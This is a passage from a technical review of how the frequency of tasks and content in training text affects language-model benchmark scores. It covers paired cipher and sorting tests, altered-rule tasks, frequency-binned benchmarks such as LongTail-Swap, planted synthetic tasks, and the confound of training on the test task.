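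Some pairs cannot be matched in this way. A correctly sorted list is in alphabetical order in one version and in reverse alphabetical order in the other, and text in alphabetical order is more common. The 48-point gap for sorting may therefore reflect output probability as well as task frequency. Encoding into Pig Latin and Boar Etruscan has the same problem because the answers contain different endings. Decoding avoids it because the answer is the same English sentence for both. In the journal version, the decoding gaps were less consistent than the encoding gaps and were significant only for GPT-4 and Llama 3. Discussing the natural variants of Pig Latin, McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending may be easier than producing one. That would be an effect of output probability as much as of task frequency.

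### Are the two versions equally hard?

The comparison depends on the two versions being equally hard apart from their frequency. For ciphers, McCoy and colleagues point out that a shift of 2 should, if anything, be easier than a shift of 13, because it needs less counting. They also checked that the models could spell, since many of the tasks involve single letters but the models process tokens. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words.

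Two versions of a task that seem alike can still differ in small ways. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, shifting 13 places forward gives the same result as shifting 13 places back. A model that shifts in the wrong direction will therefore decode rot-13 correctly but fail at rot-12, which could inflate the gap between the two ciphers. Shifts of 1, 2 and 3 make a cleaner comparison because direction always matters for them, so this effect cannot explain their results.

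The two versions of the sorting task are less clearly equal in difficulty, because children learn the alphabet in one direction and most people would probably sort words more slowly in reverse. The check with numbers does not remove this doubt, because people are used to counting both up and down. McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the same items, so they acknowledge that they cannot say how far the gaps show that language models differ from humans. Testing people would also help show whether the two versions are equally difficult, although practice affects people too.

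A study can't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty if it makes items both rarer and harder. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) describes a test in which some changes to counting problems replace the objects with less common ones, while others make the lists longer. The set of rare items for each task combines all such changes, so a lower score on it could come from the unfamiliar objects or from the extra counting. Testing the two kinds of change separately would show which.

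### OpenAI's o1 and the ceiling effect

In 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same researchers tested it on five kinds of paired task from the earlier study. Most of the gaps between the common and rare versions closed. For example, on acronyms o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

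Equal scores near 100% may only reflect a ceiling effect, the loss of visible differences when a model finds both versions easy. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks more difficult:

- For sorting, they used lists in which every word began with "i", so that o1 had to compare at least the second letters. It now did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse.
- For ciphers, they used less probable sentences. With ordinary sentences, o1 did about equally well at shifts of 13 and 12. With unlikely or shuffled ones, it did better at 13.

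Output probability still had a large effect of its own. Across the sets of cipher messages, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

The researchers also compared how much reasoning o1 needed. OpenAI hid the reasoning from users but reported its length in tokens. The rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks took far more tokens than the common ones, although accuracy was nearly the same. For Pig Latin, the formulas and sorting, both versions took almost the same number of tokens. Token counts can reveal extra work that doesn't show up in accuracy, but not reliably. In sorting, the difference between the versions was clearer from accuracy on the harder lists than from token counts on the original ones.

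Adding more easy items is an expensive way around a ceiling. For two independent sets of items with true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of items needed in each version is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 13 items per version are enough to tell 80% from 32%, but it takes over 1,000 to tell 99.9% from 99%. It is usually cheaper to make the items harder.

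A floor effect is the opposite problem, in which the model fails at both versions, as Gemini 1.0 did with ciphers. A designer can avoid both problems by preparing items at several levels of difficulty, trying them on the model and using the levels where it gets some right and some wrong. Any added difficulty has to apply equally to both versions, as it did with the words beginning with "i". The levels will need updating as models improve. A gap that appears only on hard items predicts little about easy work, so the tester should report the level at which it appeared.

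### Tests of later reasoning models

Nobody appears to have published a full replication of the paired tests, with counted frequencies and matched answers, on a reasoning model released in 2025 or 2026. Several studies cover parts of the design.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tested models on English words and nonsense words encoded with letter shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12. It mainly reports results for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. With an open-ended prompt, GPT-4o decoded all the texts of English words at a shift of 3, 80% at a shift of 6 and 68% at a shift of 9. With nonsense words, it scored 28%, 40% and 32%, but each group had only 25 texts, so the differences among these three scores could easily be chance. The advantage of the common shift of 3 therefore disappeared when the answers were improbable, whereas for o1, improbable answers had made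 the advantage visible. This contrast suggests that test designers cannot assume improbable answers will always widen the gap, and should test frequency at more than one level of output probability.

Musawi and Lu attribute both patterns to memorised examples, but sensitivity to output probability would also explain the low scores on nonsense words. Their tests of reasoning models were small. QwQ-32B encoded 20% of the English texts at a shift of 3 and 8% at shifts of 6 and 9. When decoding nonsense words, it often rejected its own answers because they were not English, and it ran out of tokens. They gave DeepSeek-R1 a single nonsense text at a shift of 3. It decoded the text correctly but failed to encode it in five attempts. They did not test o1 because of the cost.

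*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) covered all 25 shifts while comparing methods of writing instructions. With a short prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting correctly decoded 98.4% of 625 seven-letter words, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o. If all ten of o3-mini's errors were on one shift, its accuracy there would be 60%, which the overall score would not show. Chen and colleagues also chose highly probable words, and o1 had shown no gap between common and rare shifts for such answers. Their result shows how far reasoning models have improved at ciphers, but it is a weak test of whether frequency still affects their accuracy.

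Much larger gaps remain in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 problems to solve in various programming languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, the best score was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 after up to five attempts with feedback on its errors. As a rough measure of frequency, Sharma and Chopra counted the GitHub projects labeled with each language. Python had 684,596, and the obscure languages had between 11 and 2,028.

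The problems are the same in every language, but Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the rare languages are also hard by design. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and a Whitespace program consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The paper's project counts also suggest that frequency is only part of the explanation. The best score in Befunge-98, which has 86 labelled projects, was higher than the best in Brainfuck, which has 2,028. No model solved any problem in Whitespace, which has 125 projects, while several solved one or two in Shakespeare, which has 11. A better comparison would use two languages with the same structure but different vocabularies, one of them rare or newly invented.

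### Altered rules

A tester can also create a rare version by changing a rule of a familiar task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They asked models to add numbers in base 9 and to run programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. They also asked models to judge whether chess opening moves were legal when the knights and bishops started in each other's places. Other tasks involved compass directions on a rotated map, chords on a guitar with unusual tuning and logical arguments from false premises.

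In Wu and colleagues' notation, a task is a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an answer under a set of conditions *w*:

$$y=f_w(x)$$

An ordinary benchmark varies the input *x* and keeps the assumed conditions *w* fixed. Wu and colleagues keep the task *f* and change *w*. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, where 7 + 5 makes one nine to carry and three left over. A model that has learned to add in general should manage both, while one that has learned only base 10 will do worse in base 9.

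The model might also fail because it ignored or misunderstood the new rule. Wu and colleagues controlled for this with a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer depends on the same rule. For addition, they asked for the number after a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 has not applied the rule. If a model passes the check but fails the sums, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation. The check is only a rough guide because Wu and colleagues had to rely on intuition to decide which questions were easier.

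Wu and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty constant by choosing number bases close to 10, and they included bases 8 and 16 as more common alternatives to 9 and 11. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but often relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

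McCoy and colleagues regard these results as a special case of sensitivity to task frequency, since the usual conditions are also the common ones. Their formulas show that a gap can appear even when neither version is the default. But an altered rule may be harder for another reason. A model that judges chess moves with the knights and bishops swapped has to set aside what it learned from ordinary games, whereas a rare cipher does not contradict the common one. Lack of practice and interference from the usual rule may therefore both lower accuracy on an altered task, so the drop may overstate how badly a model will do on work that is merely uncommon. For a user whose work often departs from familiar conventions, the drop on altered tasks may be a better guide than the drop on rare ones.

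### Constructed languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, also used unfamiliar rules but started from the opposite question. The "stochastic parrot" view is that a language model only recombines patterns from its training text. Zimmerman and colleagues tested a strong form of it, in which surface patterns, such as which symbols tend to follow one another, explain everything a model does. They described invented languages whose rules go against such patterns and gave no examples of correct output. They ran each rule 50 times on each of five set-ups: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without a reasoning stage.

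One experiment used letter pairs that are rare in English. The first prompt listed the pairs and asked for a story in a new language built from them. Because models often repeat what is in a prompt, a second prompt included the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. A third asked for an English story without giving the list. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of letter pairs that came from the list was 57% with the first prompt, 0.2% with the second, and zero with the third. OLMo and Qwen with reasoning showed the same pattern. Llama, which had no instruction tuning, barely used the listed pairs, and its results did not differ reliably between the first two prompts.

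Other rules required the models to add an unrelated second verb or to translate sentences into an invented code. In the hardest translation task, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, but some models occasionally produced it exactly. To check that the models had not seen the material before, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight training corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated passages. They conclude that the models can follow the meaning of an instruction even when it conflicts with familiar patterns, although those patterns still strongly affect what the models write.

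These results contradict the strong claim that Zimmerman and colleagues tested, but not the prediction by McCoy and colleagues, which is only that rare tasks are harder. Wu and colleagues also found scores above chance alongside the large drops. The studies differ mainly in their criteria for success. Zimmerman and colleagues accept a clear shift toward the rule, even if most of the output is wrong, because one convincing case refutes a claim that something never happens. Predicting a model's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks requires knowing how often it succeeds and how much worse it does than on familiar ones. The constructed languages could provide that comparison if each unusual rule were paired with an equally complex rule that followed ordinary English patterns.

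## Sampling test items from common to rare content

In a paired test, the tester changes the task, for instance from one cipher to another. The tester can also keep the task fixed and vary the words, numbers or names inside the items. Multiplying 23 by 18 is the same task as multiplying 24 by 18, but 24 appears more often in text. Users probably bring unusual content to a model more often than unusual tasks. For example, summarizing a letter is a very common task, even if the letter is full of rare surnames and chemical names.

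### Building the bins

The tester first counts how often each item's content appears in the training text, using the tools described earlier. Most items contain several words, so the tester has to choose which to count. If an item is about one particular word, that word is the obvious choice. Otherwise, the rarest word's count is often better than an average over all the words, because common words can raise the average and hide the word that causes trouble. When the training text is secret, Wikipedia page views may be an adequate substitute for counts of names. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two measures for 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products, and found a strong correlation.

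Next, the tester sorts the items into frequency bins, preferably with each bin starting at twice or ten times the count where the previous one started. A few words make up most of any text, while most words appear only a handful of times, so if every bin were 1,000 counts wide, nearly all words would fall into the first one.

Every bin then needs enough items. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent items right, the standard error of its accuracy is

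$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, 20 items give a standard error of about 9 percentage points, 400 items give 2 points and 1,600 give 1 point. Ordinary text will not supply that many items about rare words, so the tester usually has to write or generate them, keeping their length and difficulty similar across frequency bins. Items about the same word are not independent, so a hundred questions about five rare words provide little information about rare words beyond those five.

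The result is a curve of accuracy against frequency, with a standard error for each bin. Unlike an overall average, the curve does not depend on how many items the tester happened to put in each bin.

### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

This kind of analysis goes back to Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They counted whole numbers in the Pile and tested three open models trained on it, the largest of which was GPT-J. For multiplication and addition, they combined first numbers below 100 with second numbers from 1 to 50, which made 5,000 problems per task. They averaged the accuracy for each first number over all the second numbers, and defined the performance gap as

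$$\Delta=\text{accuracy on the most common 10\%}-\text{accuracy on the least common 10\%}$$

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right. The gap in accuracy was 77.6 points, so it must have scored at least 77.6% on the most common numbers and at most 22.4% on the least common. It got 88.2% of the additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. The multiplication gap grew to 89.9 points when Razeghi and colleagues sorted the problems by how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct answer.

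Even the "rare" numbers in this test appear millions of times in the Pile, so the model had not simply failed to learn what they were. But common numbers may also be easier to multiply, as 10 and 20 are. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say they may have missed such confounders. Comparing neighbouring numbers removes part of this problem, and GPT-J's accuracy still differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24. The groups of most common and rarest numbers also contain only about ten different first numbers each, so a few unusually easy ones could considerably affect the accuracy gap.

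The gap is hard to interpret without the average accuracy. When GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, it scored 76.5% with two examples, and the gap was 38.8 points. With eight examples it scored 99.6% and the gap was zero. The gap was also zero when it converted minutes to seconds without any examples, because it got almost everything wrong. The same ceiling and floor effects can hide a difference between paired tasks.

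### LongTail-Swap

*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with many more words and properly filled bins. It uses the 10-million-word and 100-million-word corpora of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on roughly as much text as a child hears. Because the corpora are public and small, the researchers could count every word exactly. The bins hold words that appear zero times, once, 2–4 times, 4–8 times and so on, up to 512 times or more.

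For each word, they had a large language model write a sentence. They then paired sentences and swapped the two words, as in their example:

- "The cat is sleeping on the mat" became "The boat is sleeping on the mat".
- "The boat is sailing on the sea" became "The cat is sailing on the sea".

The tested model passes a comparison if it gives the original sentence a higher probability than the altered one. In this method, called log-likelihood scoring, the tester takes the most probable option as the model's answer, and the model writes nothing. Favouring the more common word does not raise a model's overall score, because each word appears once in a correct sentence and once in an incorrect one.

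An item about a word that appears only once in the corpus might be impossible to solve. To check, Algayres and colleagues replaced the word with an invented one, "blick", in a training sentence and gave that sentence to the large model. They kept the item only if the model could then identify which new sentence used "blick" correctly.

For the larger corpus, the word-meaning part of the benchmark has between 2,111 and 2,978 sentence pairs in each bin. Some bins in other parts have fewer, such as the 162 agreement pairs for the most common words in the smaller corpus, but the reported standard errors are all below 2 points. The researchers also sorted BLiMP, an established grammar benchmark, into the same bins. Of its pairs testing agreement between words like "this" and their nouns, 6,290 fell into the most common bin and 13 into the rarest. All 4,000 of its quantifier pairs fell into the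 most common bin. BLiMP's standard error reached 20 points in some bins, so BLiMP could not have revealed a problem with rare words.

The researchers tested eight types of model, each trained once on each corpus. The table shows how far average accuracy fell from the most common bin to the rarest.

| What the items test | Fall, 10-million-word corpus | Fall, 100-million-word corpus |
|---|---|---|
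| Word meaning ("cat" or "boat") | 31.9 points | 29.1 points |
| Word form ("sleep" or "sleeping") | 19.9 points | 17.5 points |
| Agreement ("the strategist analyzes") | 12.6 points | 7.9 points |
| Average | 20.8 points | 16.3 points |

The models scored above chance (50% on these items) even for the meaning of words that appeared only once in their training text. Their scores also differed more on rare words, so a benchmark of common words would have made the models look more alike than they are. With the larger corpus, the difference between the best and worst model was 2.1 times as large in the rarest bin as in the most common one. For word meaning, it was 3.8 times as large.

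A developer cannot take a threshold from one model, such as "words seen 100 times are safe", and apply it to a model trained on a different corpus. A word that appeared four times in the larger corpus, for example, was usually better learned than one that appeared four times in the smaller corpus, although the models were about the same size. Algayres and colleagues suggest that the additional text helps a model interpret the contexts in which rare words appear.

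### Word overlap with the training text

Bins compare items for the same model. One can also hold the benchmark fixed and compare models trained on different text. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, did this with a measure of how well the words of a benchmark match those of a corpus:

$$H(Q,P)=-\sum_{w}Q(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

Here *Q*(*w*) is the word *w*'s share of all words in the benchmark, and *P*(*w*) is its share in the corpus. A word that makes up one in 1,024 words of the corpus contributes 10 bits each time the benchmark uses it, and a word half as common contributes 11. A lower total means the benchmark matches the corpus more closely.

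Earlier work had mostly used existing models. *Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026), for example, related the popularity of the words in test items to performance. Existing models differ in size and training method as well as training text, so Kim and colleagues trained their own from scratch at three sizes, using the same method each time. They trained them on C4 and three other collections of web text. Across ten benchmarks, a closer match between training text and benchmark was associated with better performance. The table gives the results of their largest models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text.

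| Corpus | ARC-Easy: mismatch in bits | ARC-Easy: accuracy | HellaSwag: mismatch in bits | HellaSwag: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 73.7% | 11.21 | 46.6% |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.2% | 11.06 | 48.5% |
| C4 | 11.65 | 60.8% | 11.04 | 49.0% |

The order of the corpora is reversed between the two benchmarks, so the pattern can't be due to one corpus being better overall. Nearly all the benchmark words appeared in every corpus, so the corpora differed mainly in how often the words appeared.

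Kim and colleagues describe this comparison as an association. A corpus that uses school science vocabulary more often also contains more explanations of school science, so the comparison does not show that word frequency causes the difference in accuracy. They then ran an experiment within single corpora. From DCLM, they selected the 20% of documents whose words best matched seven benchmarks, trained a model on them, and compared it with a model trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text. For the smaller of two model sizes, average accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose from 58.9% to 62.5%. On four other benchmarks it barely changed, at 46.6% and 46.2%. Copied test items explain little of the gain. In one matched pair of runs, 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain remained after the researchers removed documents that shared long strings with the benchmarks.

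The experiment shows that the choice of documents affected accuracy, but it cannot separate the effect of the words from that of the topics and styles that come with them. Selecting documents by similarity of meaning raised accuracy on the seven benchmarks slightly more than word matching did, to 63.0%, although it reduced the mismatch by only 0.09 bits, compared with 0.25 for word matching. Word matching did better at the larger model size and on the other corpus, but close word overlap was not the only way to raise accuracy.

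The measure also does not show which items in a benchmark are hard, and its values cannot be compared between benchmarks. It is more useful as a warning about rankings. A model whose training text shares a benchmark's vocabulary may lead on that benchmark but lose its lead on work with a different vocabulary. All the main results are for models without instruction tuning, so the warning is less certain for the chatbots that most people use.

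### Why noun frequency hardly mattered for grammar

An older result seems to contradict this. Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, tested how well GPT-2, BERT and Transformer-XL handled the grammar of several hundred nouns. They put each noun into ten kinds of sentence and made an ungrammatical version of each sentence. For example, they changed "The cat next to the boys jumps" to "The cat next to the boys jump". A noun's score for each kind of sentence was the difference in log-probability between the correct and incorrect versions, averaged over 500 sentences.

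Models scored consistently higher on some nouns than on others, and the same nouns often scored higher in more than one model. But a noun's frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation, or a correlation of about 0.03. Scores were no lower for nouns that appeared around 100 times than for nouns that appeared a million times.

The task is probably the main reason for the difference. To make a verb agree with a noun, a model needs to know only whether the noun is singular or plural, and the rule is the same for every noun. Yu and colleagues taught GPT-2 and BERT an invented noun, "wug", with five sentences. With two of the three kinds of sentence they tried, the models then performed nearly as well on "wug" as on real nouns. Learning what a word means takes more examples, and in multiplication each pair of numbers has its own answer. In LongTail-Swap, rarity reduced agreement scores the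 least, which fits this explanation. For models trained on the larger corpus, the link between frequency and agreement scores was too weak to distinguish from chance. Kim and colleagues also found that word overlap did not help with grammar. On BLiMP, the model trained on the best-matching corpus scored 61.0%, while the other two scored over 80%.

The range of frequencies matters too. Transformer-XL was trained on a corpus about the size of the larger BabyLM corpus, and a noun that occurs 100 times in a corpus of that size would be in the fourth-highest of the eleven LongTail-Swap bins. Most of the words Algayres and colleagues call rare are much rarer. Yu and colleagues also left out nouns whose singular and plural forms split into different numbers of tokens. This probably removed many uncommon nouns, which tokenisers tend to split. But range cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-J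 had trouble with numbers that appear millions of times.

The models in LongTail-Swap are also small, with about 125 million parameters. Accuracy fell less from common to rare words in those trained on 100 million words than in those trained on 10 million, so models trained on far more text may have flatter curves at the same word counts.

Differences in scoring could account for some of the remaining difference. Yu and colleagues used an average that reflects how strongly a model prefers the correct sentence, whereas accuracy only reflects whether the model prefers it. A model could have the same average preference for a rare noun as for a common one but fail more often on the rare one. Frequency can also explain little of the variance even when accuracy differs noticeably between frequency bins. If a model got 95% of common items and 85% of rare ones right, with equal numbers of each, frequency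 would explain less than 3% of the variance in individual answers. But averaging over 500 sentences removes most of the noise that makes this figure so low, so Yu and colleagues would probably have noticed a large effect on nouns in this range.

Frequency effects also appear in larger models and in tests that score written answers rather than log-likelihoods. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, asked twelve models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, to unscramble fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Only an exact match counted as correct. In a pilot analysis, the models recovered common expressions more often than rare ones, though they often failed on even the most common. Because frequency was counted for the answer itself, the advantage for common expressions may come from output probability.

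Content frequency may matter more for some tasks than for others. A quick first step is to test only very common and very rare content. If the two scores are close, and neither is near the ceiling or the floor, the designer should work on another task instead of filling all the frequency bins for this one.

### From the curve to a forecast

Once accuracy in each bin is known, a user can combine the bins in the proportions of their own work. If *u*ᵦ is the share of use that falls into bin *b*, and *a*ᵦ is the accuracy in that bin, then

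$$\text{expected accuracy in use}=\sum_b u_b\,a_b$$

In an invented example, a model gets 95% of common items and 60% of rare items right. On a test with 80% common items, it would score 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%. A user whose work has 40% common items should expect 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74%.

LongTail-Swap's overall score weights every frequency bin equally. This is reasonable for finding models that learn rare words well, but the score would predict performance in use only for someone who needs words seen once in training as often as words seen 512 times or more.

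The formula also shows why the rare bins need so many items. If the bins are independent, the standard error of the forecast is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_b u_b^2\,\text{SE}_b^2}$$

If the test in the example has 400 common items and 100 rare ones, the standard error of the 74% forecast is 3.0 points. Using 250 of each reduces it to 1.9 points without adding any items.

The forecast's most important assumption is that the model will be as accurate on the user's items as on test items in the same bin. Equally rare words can differ in difficulty. If the rare test items are about old-fashioned household objects and the user's are about drug interactions, the model might get only 45% of the user's rare items right, which would lower expected accuracy from 74% to 65%. The formula does not require frequency to cause the errors, but if frequency is only a proxy for difficulty, the two must be related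 in the user's work as they are in the test. A user can check the assumption by scoring a small sample of their own items in each bin.

The bins must also be narrow enough for accuracy to be roughly constant within them. An open-ended top bin can contain both a word seen 600 times and one seen a million times, and the user's words may cluster at one end. The user also has to count their items in the same corpus and by the same rule as the tester, and use similar prompts and scoring.

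Finally, the forecast depends on accurate shares of use. In the example, moving 10% of the work from one bin to the other changes the forecast by 3.5 points. A firm can estimate its shares from a random sample of past requests, but those shares may change once people learn what the model does well. None of the studies in this section compared a reweighted score with a model's accuracy in actual use.

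## Controlling what models have practised before the test

Counts from a corpus cannot show that practice is why models do better on common tasks, but researchers can test this by controlling the amount of practice. If they train their own model, they can add an invented task to its training text at a rate they choose. If they use existing models, they can give every model in the comparison the same extra practice before the test.

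### Planting invented tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues took the first approach in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained OLMo models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with invented tasks mixed in. For each task they picked 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and gave each one a hidden value from 0 to 99. Every example is three tokens long, with two inputs and an answer:

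- **Comparison.** The answer shows whether the first value is smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", the token "pony" means that it is. A different token, "provisional", means that it isn't.
- **Modular addition.** The answer is the token whose value is the sum of the two inputs, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100. If the inputs are worth 60 and 70, the answer is the token worth 30.

Ordinary text is very unlikely to contain these tasks, so the planted examples are the model's only practice. Each task has 10,000 possible examples. The researchers planted half of them and tested the models on the other half, so a model could not answer by memorising the planted ones.

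The planted tasks ranged in frequency from 7.8 in a thousand down to 2.4 in a hundred million, or from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Over a full run of 50,000 batches, the rarest version would appear about 5,000 times.

The larger models learned tasks at frequencies too low for the smaller ones to learn them. Only the larger models learned modular addition, and only at the higher frequencies. Runs with the same model size differed only in how often the planted task appeared, so frequency must have caused the differences in their results.

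To check that the planted tasks resembled real ones, the researchers tracked two tasks that occur in ordinary text. One was completing "it has increased from 40 to" with a larger number, and the other was adding two numbers below 100. The models learned the planted comparison task and these natural tasks in order of frequency.

Spacing also mattered. In another set of runs, the researchers kept the total number of examples the same but planted them in bunches, for instance 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in each batch. Short gaps between bunches made almost no difference, but models did worse on the task when the gaps were long. A corpus count would be the same in both cases. Developers usually shuffle their training text, so spacing probably matters most for material they add only at certain stages of training.

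### Why rare tasks need larger models

Huang and colleagues explain these results as competition for the model's capacity. Every batch adjusts the same parameters, so in a small model, adjustments for common material undo what the model learned from the last rare example before the next one arrives. A large model has enough capacity to learn the common tasks well. Those tasks then cause only small adjustments, and what the model learns from rare examples can build up.

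The researchers derived a more exact rule for a simplified network that learns many regression tasks at once. To solve a task, the network needs certain features, which are patterns in the input that help it work out the answer, and it has room for only a limited number of them. The utility of feature *j* of task *k* is

$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

where πₖ is the share of training examples that come from the task and λₖ,ⱼ is how much the feature reduces the error on it. A network with room for *N* features ends up with the *N* that have the highest utility.

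In an invented example, a common task makes up 90% of the training examples, and its three features reduce its error by 10, 3 and 1. Multiplied by the task's frequency, these reductions give utilities of 9, 2.7 and 0.9. A rare task makes up the other 10%, and its one feature reduces its error by 10, for a utility of 1. A network with room for two features learns nothing about the rare task, although a single feature would solve it. With room for three, it learns the rare task and leaves out the common task's least useful feature. If the rare task made up only 5% of the examples, its feature would have a utility of 0.5, and the network would need room for four features to learn it.

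When the researchers trained such networks on 32 tasks, the results matched the rule. Training for up to ten times longer did not reduce the error further, so the small networks did not just need more time to learn.

The rule is proved only for the simplified network, but measurements inside the OLMo models fit the same explanation. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, Huang and colleagues measured how closely the adjustments from ordinary text matched the direction that mattered for the task, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged almost exactly 0, so ordinary text barely disturbed what the model had learned about the task. The researchers do not present this as a complete account, since larger models can also represent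 more complicated solutions and may learn more from each example.

The main lesson for test designers is that how often a task must appear in training text before a model does it reliably depends on the model's size. The thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found for facts suggested this, but they had only three models to compare. Designers therefore cannot reuse one model's curve of accuracy against frequency for a model of another size. The result also matters to a firm that wants to replace a large model with a cheaper, smaller one. The two might score about the same on a benchmark of common tasks, and the firm would discover the difference only when rare tasks came up.

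It is unclear how far the lesson extends. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, the tasks were only three tokens long, and the models had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. None of the models tested had been trained for much longer than usual for its size, as many recent small models are.

### Many planted experiments in one run

Training a model from scratch for each planted task is expensive. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced the cost by running ten experiments during a single training run. They trained models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, and the ten experiments together changed only 1.8% of the text.

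In one experiment, researchers replaced 0.09% of the training text with artificial grade-school mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on this text solved such problems significantly better than a comparable model trained without them. It also did slightly better on problems that needed more steps than any it had practised. A small amount of practice can therefore raise a score, even if counting examples on the web would not reveal it.

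In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk set a target for how well the model should know some invented facts. Every 1,000 training steps, a program checked the probability that the model gave to the facts and adjusted how often they would appear next. The final probability was 0.05, fairly close to the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly. With a higher target, a tester could use the same method to estimate how often a task must appear in training before a model becomes reliable at it.

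Experiments that share a training run might affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this by adding the experiments' data while continuing to train existing models, and found negligible interactions. They also reproduced the main results of five earlier studies that had used separate runs. Someone who added several similar tasks to a very small model's training data would need to repeat the check, since competition for the model's limited capacity should be strongest there.

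### Training on the test task

Most testers cannot control how models are trained, and the models they compare have had different amounts of practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied one source of these differences, which they call training on the test task. The term covers any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining corpus, or choose the corpus that leads to better benchmark scores.

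Training on the test task means practising the kind of question a test uses, as a student does with old exam papers. It is a separate problem from leakage, in which the training text contains the test items themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. But it makes scores harder to compare, and searching the training text for copies of test items will not detect it.

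They tested 56 models that had been through pretraining but not instruction tuning, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind, and fitted the regression

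$$A=\alpha\max(0,\ \log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\varepsilon$$

Here *A* is a model's accuracy and *C* is the amount of pretraining computation, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Accuracy stays at the level of guessing, *r*, until log *C* reaches a threshold *c*ₑ, and then rises with slope α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random error. The coefficient of interest, θ, is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one that used the same amount of computation.

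That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the advantage was about half a percentage point on both tests and no longer statistically significant. They found similar patterns in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

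After equal fine-tuning, the models still differ in total practice because they started with different amounts. The method works if practice has diminishing returns, meaning that the same exercises help an unpractised model more than a practised one. The older models did improve much more than the newer ones, and some went from guessing to well above chance.

Release date only roughly indicates how much a model has practised, so the researchers also created a difference in practice by fine-tuning copies of older models on the practice material. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

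This shows that equal fine-tuning can remove an advantage that comes from practice, but not that every advantage it removes is superficial. If a developer's choice of training text made a model better at arithmetic, fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems might bring the other models up to the same level, but until then the better model would have been more useful to anyone who needed arithmetic.

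### Practice with a question format

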